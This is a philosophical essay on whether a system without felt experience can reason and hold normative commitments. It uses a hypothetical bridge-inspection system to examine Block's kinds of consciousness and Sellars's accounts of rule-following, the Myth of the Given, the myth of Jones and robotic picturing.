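# Can a non-conscious system be a rational agent with normative commitments?

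## What the question asks

Rational agency is the capacity to judge and act for reasons. Rational agents also take on normative commitments. When they make a claim, form an intention or accept a rule, they bind themselves to infer and act accordingly, and others can rightly criticise them if they don't. The people who do this in everyday life also have conscious experiences, such as feeling pain and seeing colours. Philosophers dispute whether their reasoning depends in any way on such experiences, and much of the dispute uses terms from work on language, knowledge and mind since the 1950s.

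Suppose a highway authority uses a computer system to inspect bridges. The system feels nothing. After processing the photographs and records of one bridge, it reports that the bridge is unsafe. An engineer asks why, and it answers that a crack in a main girder has grown from four centimetres to ten since the last survey. The engineer points out that the last survey recorded the crack in inches. The system checks, finds that the crack has hardly changed, and withdraws the claim.

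The authority could have closed the road because of that first statement, just as it could have relied on a strain gauge with a warning light, since an output only has to be reliable to be useful. A commitment involves more. According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom (2018), someone who makes a claim takes responsibility for it, and others can always ask whether the speaker is entitled to it by having adequate reason or authority. Understanding the claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. Someone who calls the bridge unsafe has to deny that a loaded lorry can safely cross, owes some evidence such as the crack, and cannot also clear the bridge for traffic.

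Nobody holds a gauge to commitments like these. If its warning light comes on when the bridge is sound, an engineer recalibrates it or blames the installer. But suppose the inspection system approves a forty-tonne lorry an hour later without withdrawing its earlier claim. Either it has gone back on a commitment of its own, or it has a fault and any blame belongs to the people who built it.

### Which consciousness is missing

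The word "conscious" covers several conditions, and the bridge inspector might lack any of them. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) provides the standard way of separating them. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and instead points to examples, such as having a pain, or the difference between hearing a sound as coming from the left and as coming from the right.

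Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. Block gives report the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. In blindsight, some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess reliably when made to choose between, say, a vertical and a horizontal line. As an illustration of access consciousness, Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who needs no prompting. The knowledge that there is an X in the blind field pops into this person's thoughts without any visual experience of an X, and is then available for reasoning like any other knowledge.

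No such patient seems to exist, and several writers have concluded that experience must be what makes information usable in reasoning. Block thinks this conclusion is premature, since the patients' trouble may equally lie in the mechanisms that give them access to information. He also describes the reverse case, in which a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. He thinks the person experienced the noise all along but had no access to it until noon.

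Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of one's thoughts and acts as one's own. One possible test is to put coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised primates and watch what they do when they wake and see themselves in a mirror. Chimpanzees between seven and fifteen years old usually try to wipe the spots off, monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Dogs at first treat their reflections as strangers. Block says that dogs may well lack self-consciousness, but that no one should deny they feel pain.

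The question about the bridge inspector depends on which kind of consciousness the inspector lacks. Without access consciousness, its information about the crack could influence its verdict but never serve as a premise. It would be like the ordinary blindsight patient, who is often right but can't say why, and few would call it a reasoner. Without self-consciousness, it might still infer the danger from the crack, but it is hard to see how it could retract a claim as its own. A record of which speaker made which claims may or may not be enough for that. If it lacks only phenomenal consciousness, nothing in the story has to change. The inspector can still use the measurement, give its reasons when asked and act on the correction. This is the hardest version of the case, and the one "non-conscious" normally means.

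People who agree that some status "requires consciousness" can therefore disagree about the inspector. Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility and that felt quality is unnecessary. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva 2019) argues against him.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) reject the division into kinds. They argue in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that phenomenality and access are both necessary for consciousness, so a state with only one of them is unconscious. Phillips (2026) replies in *In defense of a distinction* that a definition cannot settle whether experience ever occurs without access. This dispute matters a good deal to neuroscience but has little bearing on the example of the bridge inspector. Mudrik and colleagues grant that access does not logically entail experience, and they give the example of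 an AI system that has access to its internal states without necessarily being conscious. They and Block would be describing the same system, though they would call the inspector unconscious and Block would call it access-conscious.

Philosophers call the extreme version of the case a zombie, an imagined being that functions and behaves like a conscious one but has no phenomenal consciousness. Block's example is a robot computationally identical to a person, whose silicon brain does not support experience. He thinks such a robot is conceivable but concedes that this is very controversial. How close the match has to be depends on the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a zombie must be like a human being in all physical respects to refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate might lack experience.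 The bridge inspector need not duplicate a person at all, so one can take that case seriously without taking a view on physicalism. Zombies are useful mainly because they isolate a further question, which Smithies (2012) asks in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*: If there could be a functional duplicate of a person that felt nothing, would it have beliefs, and would it reason?

### Fitting a norm and following it

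In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), an essay that set many of the terms of this debate, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argues that following a rule takes more than behaving in a regular way. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but the two are not following a rule. When a person follows a rule in the serious sense, they act partly because they know or believe that the circumstances are of a certain kind, not just because the circumstances are of that kind.

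Training can make a speaker conform to a norm that the speaker does not yet grasp. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes a child who begins by uttering noises that merely sound like sentences. The parents reinforce the right patterns and discourage the wrong ones. The norm already helps to explain what the child says, because the parents have it in mind. Only later can the child criticise other speakers, and eventually itself.

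A bridge that expands in the heat conforms to the laws of physics, but it isn't following a rule. A bridge inspection system trained to print "unsafe" when cracks lengthen is influenced by a norm, though the norm may belong entirely to its makers. If the system withdraws its claim because the evidence no longer supports it, it goes further and follows a norm itself. But a system that was only trained to withdraw the claim can look the same from outside, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle by observing behavior.

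A speaker can follow a norm without consulting a rule at every step. Sellars contrasts Jones, who passes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men", with Smith, who first works out that being entitled to say the first sentence entitles him to say the second. Only Jones is inferring the second sentence from the first, because Smith is reasoning about what he may say. Inference is thus a trained pattern, even in a mature speaker. The engineer's inferences run by habit too, so it would be unfair to disqualify the bridge inspector merely because its inferences do.

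The harder demand is that a speaker must know something about its own reports. Sellars considers the suggestion that "This is green" expresses knowledge whenever it comes from a reliable tendency to say it in front of green things. He links this to what the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised as the "thermometer view", and sets two requirements for a report to express knowledge. The report must have authority, meaning that others can infer from it that something green is there. The speaker must also recognise this authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. A strain gauge easily meets the first requirement. The bridge inspector meets the second only if it knows something about its own reliability, for instance that its measurements are good in dry daylight and poor when the lens is wet.

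In section 36 of the essay that gave the debate its central image, Sellars writes that to characterise a state as knowing is not to describe it empirically but to place it in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". A state has a standing in this space, then, when one can ask for its justification and use it to justify other claims. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, points out that the image applies well beyond knowledge. Thinking of a celestial city also belongs in the space of reasons, because it too draws on concepts. Sellars's gloss does not mention feeling, but feeling might still be a hidden condition of being able to justify anything, and some of the strongest objections to a non-conscious reasoner claim that it is.

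### Thin and thick rational agency

An animal that runs from a predator does what makes sense given its desires and its awareness of the situation. It is a rational agent in the thin sense that it pursues its goals effectively. McDowell accepts this, and even accepts that the danger the animal responds to is in fact a reason. But he denies that the animal responds to the danger as a reason. To do that, it would have to step back from its inclination to run and decide whether it should be so inclined. McDowell thinks language makes this possible, because a creature that can say how things are can also step back from a circumstance and ask whether it is a reason for anything. An agent that can respond to reasons as reasons is rational in the thick sense.

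Thin agency requires little. A program that schedules bridge closures to prevent accidents, and adjusts when its forecasts fail, has some of it, and whether the program feels anything seems to matter little. The dispute is about thick agency. The inspector's exchange with the engineer resembles stepping back, but it may not be an instance of it. Perhaps asking "should I?" requires self-consciousness, or perhaps the question has no point for a being to which nothing matters.

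If Brandom is right, feeling alone is not sufficient for commitment or thick agency either. He contrasts a parrot that responds reliably to red things with a genuine observer of red things. The parrot has sentience, meaning that it is awake and able to feel, but it lacks sapience, the ability to hold and use concepts in reasoning. The bridge inspector, which offers reasons and feels nothing, is a test of whether feeling is necessary for commitment.

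### No experience, no self, no beliefs

People arguing about non-conscious reasoners often conflate three denials: that a system has felt experience, that it has a self, and that it has beliefs. One can seemingly accept any one of these and reject the others. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies that selves exist and holds that people have only a self-model, a system's representation of itself as a whole, but he does not conclude that nobody feels pain. Someone else might reject everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a bad theory of what goes on in people's heads, but still insist that pain is real.

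In the bridge inspector case, we assume only that the system has no experience. It may or may not have a self-model. Whether it believes that the bridge is unsafe is part of the dispute, so the claim that it believes nothing because it feels nothing needs an argument. Denying that beliefs exist would not single out the inspector, since the engineer would have none either.

Sellars holds that to reason is to take part in a public language governed by norms. Brandom builds on this, arguing that having a commitment requires sapience and a place among speakers who hold one another to what they say. Feeling has no special role in his account. Ray Brassier, who draws on both Sellars and Metzinger, argues that a rational subject can survive the loss of the self. Smithies and others reply that believing and reasoning depend on felt experience, so a zombie could do neither. Others think the missing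 requirement is self-consciousness, or caring how things turn out. A last group doubts the contrast between the inspector and the engineer. Some do so because they think anything that functioned just like a conscious being would be conscious, and others because they think talk of experience or belief is mistaken even about people.

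## Sellars on how speakers come to have norms and to know their own thoughts

According to Sellars, a speaker who knows by looking that something is green must also know that such reports are reliable. This makes it hard to see how a child could acquire its first piece of knowledge, since having it would already require having several others. The child can't start by following the rules of its language either, because following a rule requires knowing something about when it applies. To explain how children do start, Sellars describes how adults train them to speak. He then invents a story about how people who could already speak came to know their own thoughts. Feeling plays a much smaller part in both accounts than most philosophers since Descartes would have expected.

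### Sensing red and knowing that something is red

An older answer is that experience supplies the beginning. Someone looks at a tomato, has a sensation of red, and simply by having it knows at least that something red is present to them. Everything else they know rests on items like this one. Sellars calls this idea the Myth of the Given. His first target is the theory that people directly sense private items, such as patches of colour, which he calls sense contents. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the classical defenders of this theory hold three claims that cannot all be true:

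1. Anyone who senses a red sense content knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
3. People do have to learn how to know facts such as "this is red".

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If a newborn can sense without learning, and sensing is a kind of knowing, then the newborn knows facts without learning. Giving up the third claim would mean saying that babies are born able to classify things, which Sellars thinks most empirically minded philosophers are strongly inclined to deny. Giving up the second would separate "sensing" from ordinary tickles and itches, which nobody has to learn to have. Sellars in effect gives up the first, holding that knowledge may well require sensations but that having a sensation is not yet knowing anything.

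The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* reconstructs the wider argument as a dilemma. A foundation for knowledge would have to support other beliefs without depending on any of them. A bare sensation does not have the form of a statement, so it cannot serve as a premise to support other beliefs. "This looks red to me" can serve as a premise, but Sellars argues that someone who knows it must also know other things, such as how red things look in normal light. Because he examines possible foundations one at a time, his argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who believes in a foundation, but it can't exclude one he never considered.

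Sellars holds that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". In his reading, Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about how people form general ideas, such as that of a triangle or of colour in general, but all three assumed that a sensation of crimson by itself makes a person aware of crimson as a kind. On his view, a baby can have the sensation and turn its head towards red things without being aware of anything as red. Nor can anyone get a concept by noticing things of the right sort, because noticing them as that sort already requires the concept.

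Sellars still accepts that sensations of red may cause people to connect the word "red" with tomatoes and fire engines. But the word stands for the colour of the fire engine, and the sensation is part of the mechanism by which people learn to use it correctly. The argument doesn't settle whether a different mechanism, such as a camera, could serve the same function.

### Rules for someone who cannot yet follow rules

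A child could not acquire the concept of red by following, in the serious sense, a rule such as "when you see something red, say 'red'". To follow the rule, the child would first have to know that the thing in front of it was red, and so would already need the concept that the rule was meant to teach. Explaining the child's learning this way would therefore reintroduce the given.

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars adds a second reason for rejecting this picture. Someone can decide to look in the next room but cannot decide to take it that there is a burglar in it. Perceiving, inferring and willing are not actions in this sense. If every use of language were an action, perceiving, inferring and willing would have to take place outside language, in pure thought, and words would only be tools for passing the results to other people. To avoid this Cartesian view of language,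 Sellars needs a kind of rule that applies to things people don't do on purpose.

Sellars distinguishes two kinds of "ought". A rule about what one ought to do requires an action in certain circumstances, and only someone who understands both can follow it. A rule about what ought to be the case says how something should be. A clock ought to show the right time, though no clock can obey an instruction. Sellars's example is that people ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved. The feeling can be correct or incorrect, but it isn't an action a person can simply carry out.

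If a child ought to respond to red things by saying "red", then its parents ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about, so they smile, repeat the word and correct mistakes. Because the parents obey a rule about what to do, the child comes to satisfy a rule about what ought to be the case.

Sellars calls behaviour "pattern-governed" when it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce that pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. Whoever behaves this way need not intend the pattern. Parents shape a child's speech in this way, as natural selection shaped the dances of bees.

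Three types of pattern-governed behaviour are essential to any language. In a language entry transition, a speaker responds with suitable words to something perceived or to certain states of their own, as when an engineer sees a crack in a girder and says "That's a crack." In an intra-linguistic move, the speaker goes from some sentences to others, such as from "The crack has doubled in length" to "The girder is weaker than it was." In a language departure transition, the speaker says "I will now close the road" and closes it. Intra-linguistic moves include many that logic alone would not license. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of going from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", and says that the web of such inferences fixes the core of what an expression means.

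Most of the rules are constraints, which specify combinations that a speaker has to avoid. Sellars asks us to imagine that Tom utters the noises "It is not raining" but is also ready to say, seriously and when the weather matters, "It is raining and it is not raining." It would then be absurd to report that Tom has said it is not raining, because the noises only count as that sentence if "not" works in Tom's speech roughly as it works in ours.

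A fluent adult's perceptions and inferences are still trained patterns, but they now cover language itself too. The adult can recognise a sentence as a sentence, draw conclusions from the fact that someone said it, and find fault with it. According to Sellars, a child fumbles with words for things, logical words and talk about talk all at once, and masters them together. He warns against picturing these abilities as a layer cake, with each kind learned on top of the one before.

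This explains how someone can come to know several things at once, but it raises a problem about evidence. To know that their reports of green are reliable, speakers must be able to cite past occasions on which the reports were right, which seems to require that they knew each time that the thing was green. Sellars replies that they only need to know it now. A speaker can remember saying "green" in front of a leaf before knowing anything about leaves or colours. This is odd but not incoherent, since an adult can similarly remember a smell from childhood and realise only now that it was gas.

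The first speakers did not need teachers who had the rules in mind, since natural selection can also produce patterns of behavior. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Sellars, people acquire individual habits through ordinary causes, and the language of knowledge and justification applies to them once they have enough habits, related in the right way. This avoids a regress of trainers but doesn't specify what counts as enough, so two observers could agree about every habit a learner has and still disagree about whether it has started to say anything.

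### The myth of Jones

So far the speaker can reason aloud and criticise what other people say, but nothing yet explains how speakers know their own thoughts. Sellars holds that noticing something requires a concept of it, so he can't accept the Cartesian view that this knowledge needs no explanation because each person knows their own mind first and best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains the difficulty by comparing a thought with a cow. A parent can teach a child what a cow is by pointing to one, but nobody can point to someone else's thought. The child also can't get the concept of a thought by noticing its own thoughts, because it would need the concept to notice them.

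Sellars's solution is a story he describes as "anthropological science fiction". According to *Wilfrid Sellars's “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument*, the story doesn't have to be true as long as it is a coherent alternative with some empirical plausibility, because Cartesians claim that things could not have gone any other way.

Sellars's story begins with people who speak only of public things. He calls their language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who tried in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to analyse talk of mental states as talk of behaviour and dispositions to behave. These people can describe rocks, rivers and each other's movements. They can use "and", "not", "all" and "some", and can say what would have happened if things had been different, but they have no words for thoughts or sensations.

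Sellars then lets the speakers in his story discuss what utterances mean. They can say that the German word "rot" means red, or that a neighbour's prediction was false. For Sellars, "'Rot' means red" tells an English speaker that "rot" plays the role in German that "red" plays in English. The statement does not describe the causes and effects of saying "rot", though it would be wrong if they did not parallel those of saying "red". Gauker (2026) sees this as an analysis of meaning in terms of translation, but adds that Sellars might have denied it. The speakers can now talk about one thing being about another. Philosophers often treat this "aboutness", or intentionality, as the mark of the mental, but in Sellars's story it first appears in talk about speech.

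Next the people learn to explain what they observe by positing things they cannot observe, as later theories explain a gas's pressure by the motion of its molecules. Such theories usually start from a model, like a crowd of tiny billiard balls, and a commentary on the limits of the comparison.

Sellars then introduces a genius named Jones, who is puzzled that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone replacing a kitchen tap who reads some of the instructions aloud, announces the next step, then goes quiet for a while and carries on just as sensibly. Jones suggests that speech is the last stage of a process that starts inside the speaker, and that this process can guide behavior even when the speaker says nothing. He calls these inner episodes thoughts and models them on speech, so they can be about things such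 as taps, and can be true or false, because utterances can. He adds that this inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound.

Jones posits thoughts as causes of behaviour, much as a physicist posits molecules. He does not use "thought" as shorthand for behaviour, which Sellars considered Ryle's mistake. Jones does not know what thoughts are made of, and they may turn out to be events in the brain.

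In the last stage, people apply the theory to themselves. Tom infers from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain, and Dick can infer the same by observing his own behaviour. Jones then trains Dick. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour supports this, and he frowns when it doesn't. In time Dick can report his thoughts correctly without observing himself, using words he first learned as part of a theory. Parents use the same method to teach a child to talk about a red ball, but here a state of the speaker prompts the words.

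This last step is the least satisfying part of Sellars's account. Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* (2006), compare Dick to an astronomer who learns Galileo's reasoning and eventually just sees the moons of Jupiter. They still find Sellars's explanation of how Dick comes to report his own thoughts "rather troublingly mysterious". The comparison is limited because the astronomer has a telescope, whereas Sellars does not say what connects Dick's thought to his report of it.

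If the step works, Dick has privileged access to his thoughts, because he can say what he is thinking without the evidence that others would need. But Sellars denies that this privacy is absolute. Behaviour counts as evidence of thought because of what the word "thought" means, so Tom can sometimes have good grounds for telling Dick that he is wrong about what he is thinking.

### A separate theory for sensations

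Jones's first theory, the theory of thoughts, partly covers perception. To say that Fred sees that there is a boulder ahead is to attribute a thought to Fred and to endorse it. But in an example from Triplett and deVries, Fred says he sees pink elephants dancing in front of him. Everyone else has a clear view and sees none. Fred seems sincere and is obviously frightened. Nobody can endorse his thought, and the theory doesn't explain why he has it.

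Jones therefore posits a second kind of inner state, the impression. Fred is in the state that a dancing pink elephant would normally have caused, though this time there is no elephant. In Sellars's preferred example, the model for an impression of a red triangle is a replica inside the perceiver, like a small red triangular wafer. The commentary again limits the comparison, since the impression is a state of the person and is neither red nor triangular. But impressions resemble and differ from one another in a way that parallels the resemblances and differences among visible colours and shapes. Sellars insists that the model is a replica, not someone's seeing a replica, because seeing involves thought and would turn the impression back into a thought. Jones then teaches his friends to report their impressions without inference, as he did with their thoughts.

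Sellars held that thoughts and sensations need separate explanations, whereas Descartes had counted sensations as a kind of thinking. For Sellars, a thought is defined by its role, in particular by what it follows from and leads to. A sensation, or impression, also has an intrinsic character. Triplett and deVries point out that this account anticipated both functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, and the complaint that functionalism leaves out what experiences are like.

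In Sellars's story, people learn to attribute and report thoughts before anyone has the concept of a sensation. This order matters for the bridge inspector. Sellars says outright that Jones does not introduce thoughts as immediate experiences, and that only philosophers will later suppose that they must be. Rosenthal defends Sellars's account of how people acquire the concept of thought, and calls the whole process "wholly independent of consciousness". He also observes that Sellars said little about consciousness as such.

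If Sellars's story about Jones is coherent, one can understand what a thought is without mentioning feeling, but it doesn't follow that something without feeling could have a thought. People understood what water was long before they had the concept of hydrogen, yet there is no water without hydrogen. A philosopher who thinks reasoning needs felt experience can accept everything Jones taught and add that only creatures with feelings have the inner episodes he discovered.

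The account of sensations is also harder to believe than the account of thoughts. Triplett, who argues against the myth in the dialogue with deVries, doubts that anyone could feel pain without having a concept of it. He says that anyone who knows what a burn feels like understands why the hand moves away from the fire. DeVries replies that the hand often starts to move before the pain registers, because the reflex takes a shorter path. Triplett concedes this about the reflex but says that pain and hunger often cause people's actions, and that hunger comes on gradually.

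Sellars could answer that a feeling can move people to act even if they don't classify it as a feeling, as presumably happens with babies. But the people in his story can construct theories about hidden causes and discuss what would have happened if the river had flooded, yet they need Jones to tell them that something inside them hurts. The story is supposed to have some empirical plausibility, but this part has rather little. The objection is weaker against his account of thoughts, because a silent calculation is easier to overlook than a toothache.

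### What the people before Jones already have

In Sellars's myth, the people before Jones are not zombies, because they have full inner lives. They see and hear, feel pain, enjoy their food, fall for optical illusions and think. Jones discovers thoughts they were already having, but until then they lack the concept of a thought or a sensation. A zombie would be nearly the opposite case, since it would feel nothing but would complain of toothache just as its conscious twin does. The myth therefore should not be cited as an example of a reasoner without feelings, since it contains none.

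These people are subject to norms before Jones teaches them to interpret one another as having minds. They argue and correct one another from the start. They can call a statement false, and they can say how people should speak as well as how they do. Suppose Tom says that a footbridge is sound and Dick shows him a rotten beam. Dick can tell Tom that what he said is false and that he should take it back, without either of them attributing a belief to the other. Jones's theory depends on these norms, because he models thoughts on meaningful speech, and speech has meaning only because speakers are subject to rules about what follows from what. The bridge inspector's exchange with the engineer needs no word for thought either, though whether the inspector's outputs amount to speech is a further question.

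Jones's theory lets people criticize unspoken reasoning, whereas before they could criticize only what someone said or did. If an engineer works out a load in her head and silently signs an order to close a bridge, her colleagues can now ask how she reached her decision and object to a step she never said aloud. She can also find the faulty step herself and drop it before anyone else hears of it.

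Talk of sincerity also seems to depend on the theory of thoughts. When Fred reports his elephants, Jones can describe him as sincere because, as Triplett and deVries note, Jones already has the theory. People who had only the earlier language could say that Tom's words were false, but they would have had trouble saying that he was lying, because lying requires a contrast between what he says and what he thinks.

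### Must a learner already think?

The most persistent objection to Sellars is that he explains thought by speech when he should explain speech by thought. Roderick Chisholm raised it in letters that he and Sellars published in 1957. Chisholm held that any statement about what words mean implicitly refers to thoughts. On his view, to say that "rot" means red is to say that Germans use it to express thoughts about red things, so nobody could understand talk of meaning without some idea of thought. Marras (1973), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, describes Sellars as reversing the classical tradition, which explained the meaning of speech by the intentionality of thought. Marras goes further than Chisholm and argues that Sellars' story is incoherent, so there could not be people with only the concepts Sellars gives them.

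Sellars agrees that thoughts cause speech, and holds that they did so before Jones came along. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, thought comes first "in the order of being" and language "in the order of knowing". But he rejects Chisholm's claim about meaning because he thinks one can say what a word means by giving its role, without mentioning what goes on in anyone's head.

The objection is stronger when it concerns a child. Parents can smile at a child for saying "red", but this reward seems useless unless the child notices that the red things are alike and takes the smile as approval of the word. Both of these are thoughts. If the child needs them to learn a language, then it can think before it has one, and the norms of language can't explain how it is able to.

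Sellars would reply that, to form the habit through reinforcement, the child has to encounter things that are alike but doesn't have to be aware that they are. Adults find this hard to accept because they imagine the child as a smaller version of themselves, lost "in a strange forest on a dark night", who dimly sees what is there and only needs the labels.

He also holds that the ability to think can develop along with the ability to speak, and denies that a child learns either one first. Silent thinking comes later. In the model of his 1974 paper, Sellars treats having a thought as candidly saying something or being on the point of saying it. A child starts by thinking out loud and then learns to keep its thoughts to itself, as if it had acquired an on-off switch. He calls this model radically oversimplified, but it shows how a child could be taught to speak without already having silent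 thoughts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars came to accept in his later work that animals represent objects as having certain characteristics and make simple inferences, such as from "Smoke here" to "Fire nearby". Human beings can also represent the principle behind the inference, that wherever there is smoke there is fire, because they have symbols for "all", "some" and "if".

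This concession makes the account of learning much more believable, because a child can bring some awareness of the world to its first lesson. But it also means giving up the claim that all awareness of kinds depends on language. The ability to recognise a general or conditional claim as such, and so to ask whether an inference is good, still depends on language. The objection has little force against this narrower claim, which is the one that matters for thick rational agency. A dog may see smoke and expect fire, but it cannot say why it expects fire, or drop the expectation because someone points out that this kind of smoke comes from a stage machine.

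## What Sellars's view implies for a robot

A dog that sees smoke and expects fire has an inner state that fits the world and guides its behavior, even though the dog can't defend the expectation. In "Being and Being Known" (1960), Sellars imagines a machine that does this on a much larger scale. He uses it to distinguish two ways a mind can relate to the world, only one of which involves the rules of a language.

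### The robot and its tape

Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas held that the mind knows a thing by taking on its form immaterially. Sellars agrees that a mind and the world it knows share a structure, but he thinks the tradition treated two different relations as one. He describes an "anthropoid robot of the future" to isolate one of them. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation, and the echoes carry the structure of its surroundings and of its own body. It records "observations" on a tape as it wanders, and adds conclusions it draws from them by deduction or by generalising from past cases. It also has wired-in "resolutions", which it applies to its circumstances. For example, if it has a resolution to stay out of water and the tape shows a pond ahead, it turns away.

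Over time the robot adjusts better to its environment. Sellars remarks that if we let ourselves talk about it in human terms, we would say that it knows more and more facts. But he puts words like "observations" and "inferences" in quotation marks. Sachs (2018), in *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’*, gives two reasons why the robot does not literally observe or infer. It has no sensations, and it can't hold itself to the norms that govern perception, reasoning and action. An engineer might conceivably fix the second shortcoming without fixing the first.

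An engineer can still say, without scare quotes, that the robot's tape comes to contain an increasingly detailed picture of the surroundings. Sellars compares the tape to a gramophone record. The grooves match the music because one process cut them and another turns them back into sound. A person who knew of neither process would see only a scratched disc. Similarly, the marks on the tape picture a pond only as part of the machinery that scans the surroundings and steers the robot.

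Sachs, in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, traces this idea to cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback. Sellars owned a copy of Norbert Wiener's 1948 book on the subject. A guided missile compares its actual course with the intended one and uses the difference to steer. On Sachs's reading, the robot improves its picture in the same way, because its errors are fed back to it as input.

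Sellars applies the comparison to people. He says that the intellect, considered as part of nature, is the central nervous system, and that patterns in the brain picture the world much as the robot's tape does. The robot tracks its surroundings without feeling anything, so tracking doesn't seem to need feeling.

### Why a good picture is not yet a claim

Sellars calls this map-like match picturing. It is a causal relation in nature between objects and inner states. The objects cause the states, and the arrangement of the states corresponds to the arrangement of the objects. In his view, something is a map because of its place in practical reasoning about how to get around. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, say picturing is poorly understood because it has to connect with action, yet Sellars describes it in terms that seem static.

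For Sellars, a word such as "red" or the German "rot" signifies, or means something, through its role in a rule-governed language.

Suppose the robot's tape puts the pond two metres too far to the left. The picture is slightly less adequate than it could be, and the robot rolls into the water and adjusts. It has not yet said anything false, and it has no obligation to retract anything. Pictures, like maps, can be more or less adequate, whereas Sellars explains truth by the rules of a language. A statement is true if those rules, given the relevant information, make it correct to assert. Klemick argues in *Sellars’ Metaethical Quasi-Realism* that for Sellars a statement can also be true without picturing anything, as with "causing pain is prima facie wrong".

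Sachs illustrates the difference with a bat and an alligator. A little brown bat that lunges at a mosquito and misses has made a mistake of a kind, but it hasn't violated a custom, because bats have none. A person who calls an alligator a crocodile has misused a word, and other speakers can correct them. Unlike the bat, which falls short of a standard that only people formulate, the person can understand the standard they broke and apply it to other speakers.

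The American philosopher Richard Rorty, a committed follower of Sellars for about twenty years, wanted to drop picturing. He suggested that people might be getting better at predicting while getting worse at picturing, and that no human could tell. Sachs replies that picturing was never supposed to justify beliefs. It is part of the scientific explanation of how animals and people find their way around. This seems the right defence, but if picturing justifies nothing, no amount of extra detail on the robot's tape will enable it to give reasons.

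In his later essay, Sachs suggests that a robot's states have meaning to the extent that we can write a translation manual for them. To write one, we have to notice what the robot responds to in surroundings we share with it, classify its inner states by what they do in its machinery, and compare them with our own words. If one state of the bridge-inspecting robot regularly arises from cracks and leads it to recommend repairs, we might translate that state as "crack". Translation helps two systems cooperate, which requires their maps to agree well enough that acting on one does not frustrate acting on the other. On Sachs's reading, a person is a system that can say or think "I am one of you" and that coordinates its maps in this way with other systems that can do the same.

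Coordination alone seems too easy to achieve to make something a person. Two driverless lorries that avoid colliding by exchanging positions over radio have coordinated their maps, but nobody would call them persons. Sachs adds that persons hold each other accountable for what they claim and do. His account depends mostly on this addition, which comes from what Sellars wrote about communities.

### Two images of a person

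Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, contrasts two conceptions of people and their place in the world. In the manifest image, people think, feel and are subject to standards they can fail to meet, and they live among solid, coloured things. This is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people. It allows careful empirical work, such as using statistics to find out which bridges tend to fail, but excludes explanations that posit things nobody can perceive. The scientific image consists of such explanations, and in it a person is a complex physical system. Sellars treats science as the final authority on describing and explaining the world, but he wants to fuse the two images, as a stereoscope fuses two views of a landscape. Brassier later draws on this contrast to argue that reason doesn't require a self.

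Sellars thinks that thoughts fit quite easily into the scientific image. He asks us to imagine following a chess game in a foreign country by telegraph. We know that White has moved a pawn, but not what the pawn is made of or how big it is. It must have some shape and size, but we know it only as whatever plays the part of a pawn. He thinks we conceive of thoughts in the same way, as inner items that relate to one another and to circumstances as sentences do. Thoughts could then be processes in the brain, with no "'qualitative' remainder" to explain. He also finds it important that speech resembles what sophisticated computers can do, and that computer circuits resemble possible arrangements of nerve cells.

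Sensations are much harder to fit in, because we conceive of them by their quality, which Jones modelled on the coloured surfaces that normally cause them. A blue surface divides into ever smaller regions that are all blue, whereas a group of neurons eventually divides into single neurons, which are not groups of neurons. Sellars calls this feature of the blue surface "ultimate homogeneity". Because groups of neurons lack it, he concludes that neuroscience as it stood had no place for sensations.

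### What it takes to say "we"

Sellars holds that a complete science of thoughts and sensations would still leave out part of what it is to think of someone as a person. When someone reports that a woman wanted to go home, thought it her duty to stay and was forced to leave, they describe her, but they also think of her as a person. For Sellars, this means thinking of oneself and her as bound by rights and duties and as belonging to one community. A community, in his sense, is a group whose members each think of themselves as members. A person's widest community includes everyone with whom they can have a meaningful conversation, and his examples of possible members include a dolphin and a Martian.

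A community's principles are its most general shared intentions (we-intentions), which have the form "We shall do this in circumstances like these." Klemick explains we-intentions with Sellars's example of a Whooping Crane Preservation Society. If two members each say "I shall save the whooping crane", they express two intentions, and one of them can give up without contradicting the other. If each says "We shall save the whooping crane", they express the same intention, and a disillusioned member who answers "We shall not" contradicts it. Without this shared intention, there would be no society, only a number of people who happen to like cranes. Sellars thinks of morality in the same way, with the general welfare in place of the crane.

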